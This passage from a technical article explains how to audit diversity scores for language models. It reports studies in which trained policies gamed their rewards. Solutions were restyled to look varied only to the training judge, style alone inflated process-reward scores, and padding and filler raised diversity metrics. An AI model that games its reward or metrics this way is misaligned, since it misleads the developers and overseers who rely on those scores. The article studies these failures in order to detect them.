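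It is also unclear what the judge was measuring. Its instructions call for a diversity score without defining diversity, and its explanations often refer to form. On the school-level mathematics problems, they listed repeated stock phrases as a weakness of the model trained for quality alone, and openings such as "Let's denote the total number" as a strength of DQO. On general instructions, they listed varied formatting as a strength. For short stories, the judge gave DQO 0.8 for its range of character names and professions, although it described the stories as having a fairly consistent structure, with retired people reflecting on their past. A judge with such vague instructions can reward form diversity just as an n-gram score does.

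Larger checks are more favourable, though they test different things. When choosing between sets of everyday sentences, GPT-4o agreed with Zhang and colleagues' annotators about four times out of five. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a language-model judge with researchers who annotated 100 stories by hand. The judge agreed with the researchers 89.9% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. These figures cover quality as well as diversity. The researchers agreed less on genre, tone and style than on quality, and the paper computes most of its diversity scores from those three labels. On these labels, the judge matched the combined human verdict slightly better than individual researchers matched each other, but the paper notes that a combined verdict can be easier to match because it evens out individual quirks.

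The judge in *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) did less well at rating the originality of 147 responses to a standard creativity test, which asks people for new uses of everyday objects. Its agreement with the average human rating was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, while two human raters reached 0.63 with each other. However, these were ratings of single responses, and a set of responses that are each original can still be repetitive.

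The results also depend on the labels. In the tests for DARLING, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini predicted NoveltyBench's labels less accurately than the small trained classifiers did, but the classifiers had the advantage of learning from labels made to the same standard as the test. Jain and colleagues' judges agreed closely with a majority of eleven people, helped by having a specific standard for each type of prompt.

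### Training against a judge

Like a metric, a judge that agrees with people may still fail as a reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* by examining how many different approaches a model uses on mathematics problems. Two correct solutions count as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or treat it from a different point of view, for example with coordinates instead of classical geometry.

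The researchers first checked their judge, GPT-5.2, on 80 pairs of solutions, each labelled by two annotators. The annotators agreed on 64 pairs, and the judge matched 62 of these. Overall, it matched 68 of the 80 final labels (85%), so it matched only 6 of the 16 pairs on which the annotators disagreed and the researchers chose the label. The judge is therefore reliable on pairs the annotators agreed on but no better than guessing on the others.

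The same pairs show why distance is a poor way to tell whether two solutions take the same approach. Correct solutions to one problem share much of their text even when their approaches differ, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer the same way. For the median problem, the overlap in words was 61%. When Lee and colleagues reworded solutions slightly, for instance by writing $mx - y + b = 0$ instead of $y = mx + b$, solutions with the same approach were further apart than solutions with different approaches, whether distance was measured with word pairs or embeddings.

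Rewards based on such scores did little to preserve different approaches. Lee and colleagues counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used 2.30 on average before training and 1.79 after training for correctness alone. It used 1.85 with DQO, 1.52 with the BLEU version of DIVER, and 1.88 with the equation version. In the 7B model, all three diversity rewards left fewer approaches than training for correctness alone. DIVER's BLEU-based score rose between steps 25 and 100 of training, but 81% of the rise came from pairs of solutions with the same approach, which is restyling that a quality gate cannot block.

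Lee and colleagues then rewarded different approaches directly. During training, another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct solutions to each problem into groups by approach. In the simplest version, each solution in a group of $m$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Eight solutions with one approach would earn 0.35 each, and two groups of four would earn 0.50 each. The second version smooths this bonus to allow for the small number of solutions, and the third pays $1/m$. Afterwards, both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the training, counted the approaches:

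| Reward in training | Accuracy | Approaches (Qwen, used in training) | Approaches (GPT-5.2, held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| With bonus $1/\sqrt{m}$ | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| With bonus $1/m$ | 29.5% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

The held-out judge counted fewer approaches after training with any of the three versions than after training with no diversity reward. With the $1/\sqrt{m}$ bonus, the number of approaches fell by 38% from the original model according to GPT-5.2, but by only 18% according to Qwen. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than Qwen before training, but fewer within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that look different only to the judge it trained with. Accuracy was slightly higher than without the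 bonus, so it did not reveal the problem.

The reversal is good evidence that the policy adapted to the Qwen judge, whose scores stopped tracking the other judge's. But the exploit barely raised Qwen's scores. Even by Qwen's count, only the smoothed bonus left the model with clearly more approaches than training for correctness alone. The experiment covers one small model, and larger models may behave differently. The conclusions don't seem to depend on GPT-5.2, because they held when Lee and colleagues repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 5.

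Apparently, nobody has yet documented a policy exploiting an equivalence classifier like DARLING's, and Lee and colleagues didn't test that method. DARLING's maths classifier may have the same weakness, since it was trained on a single language model's judgements, made under a looser definition of difference. However, DARLING's gains over 128 attempts are much larger than any from the approach bonus. With the $1/\sqrt{m}$ bonus, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 64.4% to 65.0%. The two studies used different models, problems and lengths of training, so we can't tell which difference explains DARLING's larger gains.

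Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with their judges, which apply the standard for each type of prompt. In preliminary experiments, the judges increased diversity more than the original classifier did and could also keep answers consistent where a prompt has only one correct answer. But the researchers measured diversity with the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so people or a judge not used in training still need to check the improvement.

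## How can a diversity score be audited?

An audit of a claim such as "training made the model's answers more varied" checks whether surface edits or filler could explain the higher score. The auditor needs the texts themselves from both the trained model and a baseline, ideally the same model trained without the diversity reward. Both models should answer the same prompts the same number of times, at the same temperature.

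The auditor must also decide which kind of variety the claim concerns. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, complain that researchers rarely specify this. They borrow two terms from ecology, richness (the number of species) and evenness (how equally a population is spread over them). Chen and colleagues' model named eleven cities but gave Budapest in 45 of 100 answers, so its answers were fairly rich but not very even.

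### Edit texts without changing their content

An auditor can first test the metric itself by making one kind of surface edit at a time to the baseline's answers and rescoring the set after each. For example, the auditor can put half the answers in capitals, give each answer a different greeting, or add a different unrelated sentence to the end of each. The edits have to differ between answers because shared filler usually makes texts look more alike.

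Adding greetings to the baseline model's outputs changes none of the ideas, so any rise in the score is spurious. An auditor can compare this rise with the gain that the model's developers report. If training raised the score from 0.33 to 0.45, and greetings alone raise the baseline to 0.41, then two thirds of the reported gain is achievable without any new ideas. The score alone is therefore not enough to show that the model's ideas became more varied, though the test doesn't show that the model raised its score this way.

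A metric that ignored every change would pass this test, so the auditor also needs edits that change the content and little else, such as replacing the recommended city. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to test language models that grade answers. New layouts, paraphrases and changes of length should not affect the grade, while a rewrite that breaks the grading rules should reverse it. Similarly, a diversity metric is unreliable if adding a greeting changes the score as much as giving a different answer does.

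### The stress tests in CreativeBench

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, ran edit tests on the metric for their benchmark of creative programming. They define a program's creativity as its quality times its novelty. The novelty of a program $u$ compared with a reference program $v$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(u,v) = \big(1 - \cos(e_u, e_v)\big) + \left(1 - \frac{|G(u) \cap G(v)|}{|G(u) \cup G(v)|}\right)$$

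where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are embeddings and $G$ is the set of different four-character strings in a program. Code is convenient for edit tests because renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change what the program does. The distances between the original and edited programs were:

| Edit | Embedding distance | As a share of the average distance between models | Character 4-gram distance, after canonicalisation |
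|---|---|---|---|
| One variable renamed | 0.0008 | 1% | 0.0149 |
| Formatting changed | 0.0045 | 6% | 0.0160 |
| Short comment added | 0.0075 | 9% | 0.0176 |
| Long comments added | 0.0333 | 41% | 0.0621 |

The third column uses the average distance between solutions that three different models wrote for the same 120 problems, which was 0.0813. Wang and colleagues conclude that the embedding term is stable under typical edits, and the first three rows support this. But adding long comments, which lengthened a program from 184 to 801 characters, moved its embedding by 41% of the average distance between models. The paper omits this edit from its comparison with that average and reports it only as 1.67% of the full range from 0 to 2. The full range is a poor basis for comparison because solutions to the same problem use only a small part of it.

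The last three distances in the 4-gram column are puzzling because they are not 0. Before computing this term, Wang and colleagues canonicalise the programs by standardising spaces and indentation and removing changes that affect only comments. If this worked completely, those distances would be 0. They also tried the term without canonicalisation and mention that extreme indentation can cause larger shifts, but they report no figures, so we can't tell how much canonicalisation helped.

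Length had little effect on the 4-gram distance in ordinary use. Across 54,940 pairs of programs, the distance correlated at 0.12 with the ratio of their lengths and at 0.11 with the difference. The ranking of models by creativity also barely changed when Wang and colleagues normalised the score, with a rank correlation of 0.9989 and no model moving by more than one place. It isn't clear whether they normalised the programs or the scale of the two terms. The ranking may also be stable because creativity includes quality, which the edits don't affect.

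### Canonicalise and rescore

A metric that reacts to surface edits can still give a fair comparison if neither model makes them. To find out, canonicalise both sets of answers, which means rewriting them to a standard form, and compute the scores again. Simple rules can:

- convert everything to lower case
- standardise spaces, quotation marks and dashes, and remove bold type and bullet points
- correct spelling
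- translate stray answers into the main language
- put formulas in a standard order, so that $1 + x$ and $x + 1$ match

Let $B$ and $T$ be the original scores of the baseline and the trained model, and $B'$ and $T'$ their scores after canonicalisation. The share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{T' - B'}{T - B}$$

If the gain shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, three quarters of it came from differences that the rules removed. The baseline texts need to go through the same rules because an encoder may place all lower-case texts closer together or further apart, regardless of which model wrote them.

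Rules can also destroy content. Lower-casing merges "US" with "us", and a rule that deletes all punctuation turns 3.56% into 356. Reading a random sample of the rewritten texts can reveal such errors before anyone relies on the new scores.

### Remove openings and endings

These rules leave filler in place because it consists of ordinary sentences. On tasks with a marked final answer, the auditor can delete everything after the first marked answer. This would have removed the extra problem about Bobby's dog from the GSM8K response. For other tasks, the auditor can remove the first and last sentences of every response and rescore.

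Shortening a text can change its score even if the removed part was useful. As a control, an auditor can remove the same number of words from the middle of each answer instead. If the gain falls much further when the ends are cut than the middle, much of the measured variety was in the greetings and closing remarks. If the score rises after the ends are cut, shared filler was probably hiding real differences.

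This test fails if the first sentence is the answer, as in "Go to Lisbon". A person or a language model can then mark the part of each response that answers the question, and the auditor scores only that part. *Forty Shades of Blue* applies a limited version of this during training by removing a model's hidden reasoning before computing embeddings, but it leaves in any preamble in the visible answer.

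### Match the lengths

Because length affects many diversity scores, the two sets should also have similar lengths. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares five collections of instructions used to train language models. By compression ratio, Dolly was the most diverse and Open Assistant came third, but they swapped ranks when length was controlled.

The simplest method is to cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training text, drops rewrites under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. For each rewriting method, it scores 105 rewrites per article and averages over five articles, which it picks with a fixed random seed so that others can select the same ones.

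Filler should be removed before texts are truncated, since a long preamble would otherwise use up part of the length limit. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* adds that truncation hides repetition towards the end of long texts, and that including another model in the comparison may mean truncating and rescoring the outputs of all the others.

Regression can control for length without cutting any text. This method fits a line that predicts diversity from word count and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) applies it to people's conversations, where semantic diversity had a correlation of 0.943 with word count, so length could account for about 89% of the variation in the score. However, longer conversations may contain more ideas, and the regression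 removes that variety too. An audit would be safer if it fitted the line to the baseline alone and checked whether the trained model's sets lie above it.

If the gain disappears at equal lengths, the model may only have learned to write longer or shorter answers.

### Use a metric from outside the training

Models usually do best on the metric they trained on, so the auditor needs a second one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, show why a close relative of the first is not good enough. They had a model write 20 candidate translations of each English sentence into Chinese and used a metric to choose among them. COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural networks that score translations, while chrF and BLEU count matching strings:

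| Metric that chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

In both cases, the score used to choose the translations rose the most. CometKiwi also rose both times, although it played no part in the choice, while both string-matching scores fell. String matching is an imperfect measure of translation quality too, but a comparison with human ratings showed a similar distortion in COMET's scores. Pombal and colleagues also found that COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of sentences. The averages conflicted because of a minority of them, so it helps to look at individual texts.

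A second encoder is a weak check on a policy trained on embedding distance. Self-BLEU is a different kind of metric, but it is also a weak check because filler raises the diversity score on both. A better check is a metric that responds to different edits than embedding distance does, such as the number of distinct responses according to an equivalence classifier that was not used in training. If the task has short answers, such as cities or books, a program can count the distinct ones.

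An auditor can also count features that a policy could manipulate, such as capital letters, languages and proper names. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* tested a reward that penalises stories whose number of named entities differs from the baseline's, because a policy might otherwise gain reward by using unusually many or few.

Auditors should decide what will count as a warning before they start scoring. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) did this for models trained to write grammatical Nordic languages, with a parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) as part of the reward. It flagged a model if the training parser's score exceeded an independent parser's by more than 0.20, if the model's vocabulary score fell by more than 0.10, or if more than 15% of its four-word runs were repeats.

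The first threshold failed on Icelandic, where even the untrained model had a gap of 0.465 because the independent parser was trained on historical texts. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flagged Icelandic models whose score rose on the training parser but fell below the untrained model's score on the independent parser. One training method raised the score on the training parser by 12.3 points and lowered it on the independent parser by 4.0.

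Another method was flagged, but its independent score fell by only 1.0 point, or about four outputs out of 400. A threshold for diversity should likewise allow for chance and for the gap already present in the baseline.

### Rephrase and rescore

Rule-based canonicalisation can't remove a learned writing style. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) separate style from content in *Reward Under Attack* by rephrasing the trained model's outputs. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

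They trained a small policy on competition mathematics with such a model's score as its only reward, and then tested it on new problems. The mean reward was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one. They then rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the reward dropped to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on style was therefore

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

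Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57%, the rise from 0.246 to 0.472, to content. But accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%, so the gain that remained after rephrasing hardly reflected better mathematics. Rephrasing can therefore help identify suspect gains, but it can't establish that the remaining gains are real.

The test also shows that a score can be stable when ordinary texts are rephrased but depend heavily on style once a policy has trained against it, so an audit has to include the trained model's own outputs. In an earlier experiment, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the reward by only −0.02 on average, but that experiment used a larger reward model from the same series, so the comparison is not exact.

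Applying this test to diversity is an adaptation that Tiwari and colleagues did not test. A language model would restate each answer in the same plain style, keeping every idea. It should see only one answer at a time, since it might otherwise merge similar answers or exaggerate their differences. A first round could keep any filler, to test only the effect of wording, and a second could remove everything that doesn't help answer the question.

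The formula also needs to change. Tiwari and colleagues compared the rephrased solutions with the original policy's unrephrased ones. In a diversity test, having one model rewrite everything will probably make all the texts more alike, including the baseline's, so both sets need rephrasing. The share of the gain that survives is again $(T' - B')/(T - B)$. If the baseline scores $B = 0.20$ and the trained model scores $T = 0.50$, and rephrasing lowers these to $B' = 0.15$ and $T' = 0.27$, the gain falls from 0.30 to 0.12, so 40% survives. Comparing 0.27 with the unrephrased 0.20 would give only 23%, because similarity introduced by the rewriter would count against the trained model.

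The rewriter may also mistakenly turn an unusual idea into a more common one, which would hurt a truly diverse set the most. In their earlier experiment, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check that the edits left the mathematics unchanged, and inspected by hand the edits that moved the reward by more than 0.5. For a diversity audit, people should also check a random sample, because a lost idea may hardly move the score.

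### Have people group a blind sample

None of these checks directly measures how many ideas a set of answers contains, so people have to read the answers to find out. The auditor chooses prompts at random, removes anything that identifies the model and shuffles the answers. At least two people then separately group the answers that express the same idea. They need a written rule for what counts as the same idea.

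*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) gives an example of blind judging. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of research ideas, each with one human idea and one from a language model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The professor preferred the human idea every time. The judging took about five hours, and with only one judge, the study could not measure agreement between judges.

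*GENIE* (2026) used four annotators to judge the similarity of texts, two for each pair. After a pilot round of 100 judgements, the researchers kept only annotators who followed the guidelines closely. This makes the labels more consistent, but high agreement then partly reflects who was selected.

If a model's distance score rises but people sort its outputs into no more groups than before, the model has probably learned to vary its presentation. For larger samples, a language model can do the grouping if the auditor has checked its groups against people's.

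### A worked audit

Suppose a model gives twelve answers when asked how a small library could attract more visitors. The answers contain three ideas: open in the evening, lend tools, and start a homework club. Each idea appears once plainly, once in capitals, once after a chatty greeting, and once before an unrelated fact about bridges. Before training, the model's twelve answers were four near-copies of each of the same three ideas.

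Twelve answers make 66 pairs. Each of the three ideas accounts for six pairs with the same meaning, so 18 pairs match and the other 48, or 73%, differ in meaning.

The embedding distances in this example are invented. Before training, let two copies of one idea be 0.02 apart and two different ideas 0.45 apart. The surface forms raise these distances to 0.30 and 0.50, so the mean distance after training is

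$$\frac{18 \times 0.30 + 48 \times 0.50}{66} \approx 0.45$$

Canonicalisation, including the removal of greetings and facts about bridges, returns the distances to 0.02 and 0.45. For comparison, the last row of the table has twelve plainly worded answers with a different idea in each:

| Set of twelve answers | Raw score (invented) | Canonicalised score (invented) | Pairs that differ in meaning | Distinct count |
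|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: three ideas, near-copies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 73% | 3 |
| After training: three ideas, four surface forms | 0.45 | 0.33 | 73% | 3 |
| Twelve ideas | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% | 12 |

On the raw score, three ideas with surface edits rate as high as twelve distinct ideas. Canonicalisation removes the false gain, but the resulting 0.33 is still almost three quarters of the score for twelve ideas. Even a classifier that judged every pair correctly would report that 73% of pairs differ. A pairwise average is misleading on its own because it rises quickly with the first few ideas and slowly after that. Going from three ideas to six, with two answers each, would double the distinct count but raise the share of differing pairs only from 73% to 91%.

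The count can also mislead. If ten answers suggested evening opening and the other two ideas appeared once each, the count would still be 3, but only 32% of pairs would differ. It is therefore best to report each group's size along with the count.

Suppose two people group the trained model's answers. One finds three groups of four. The other puts one of the homework-club answers with evening opening because the club would meet in the evening. Both report a count of 3, and they agree on 59 of the 66 pairs, or 89%. But most pairs differ in both groupings, so with these group sizes they would agree on about 60% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

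$$\kappa = \frac{0.894 - 0.596}{1 - 0.596} \approx 0.74$$

One disputed answer out of twelve can lower kappa from 1 to 0.74. This is one reason to repeat the exercise on many prompts, and to report the difference between the two people's counts as well as their agreement on pairs.

### What to report

A reader can only repeat or question a diversity score if the report states how the researchers computed it:

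| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Metric version | Formula, software release, n-gram lengths and any smoothing |
| Case handling | Whether the program or the tokenizer lower-cases the text |
| Encoder | Name, version, input limit and treatment of longer texts |
| Length | Average and spread for each model, and any truncation |
| Sample size | Number of prompts, answers per prompt, temperature and random seed |
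| Aggregation | All pairs, nearest neighbours or groups; within each prompt or across prompts |
| Optimisation | Whether the metric, or a related one, helped to train the model or select its outputs |
| Example outputs | Complete sets of answers to randomly chosen prompts |

An auditor needs to know a metric's formula and settings, not just its name. The formula for the compression ratio in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* gives more repetitive text a higher value, but the paper's description in words inverts the ratio, and *SPA* interprets a lower value as more repetition. In the *CreativeBench* tests, changing the encoder's chunk length moved an embedding by 0.0040, almost as much as reformatting the program did.

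*Structure Liberates* (2026) gives a fairly complete account of how it measures diversity. It compares five research plans for each set of citations and names its encoder, jina-embeddings-v3. If a plan exceeds the encoder's length limit, the program splits it and averages the vectors of the parts. For Self-BLEU, the paper reports using n-grams of up to four words with equal weights. It also uses two other measures, one based on BERTScore.

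A researcher who computes ten diversity scores and reports only the three that rose can make almost any model look diverse. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) avoids this by fixing its set of metrics in advance. Because embeddings mix meaning with style, the set includes encoders meant to capture style, which can show whether a difference is mainly in style.

Example outputs should include the ends of long answers, since this is where both mathematics studies found the padding.
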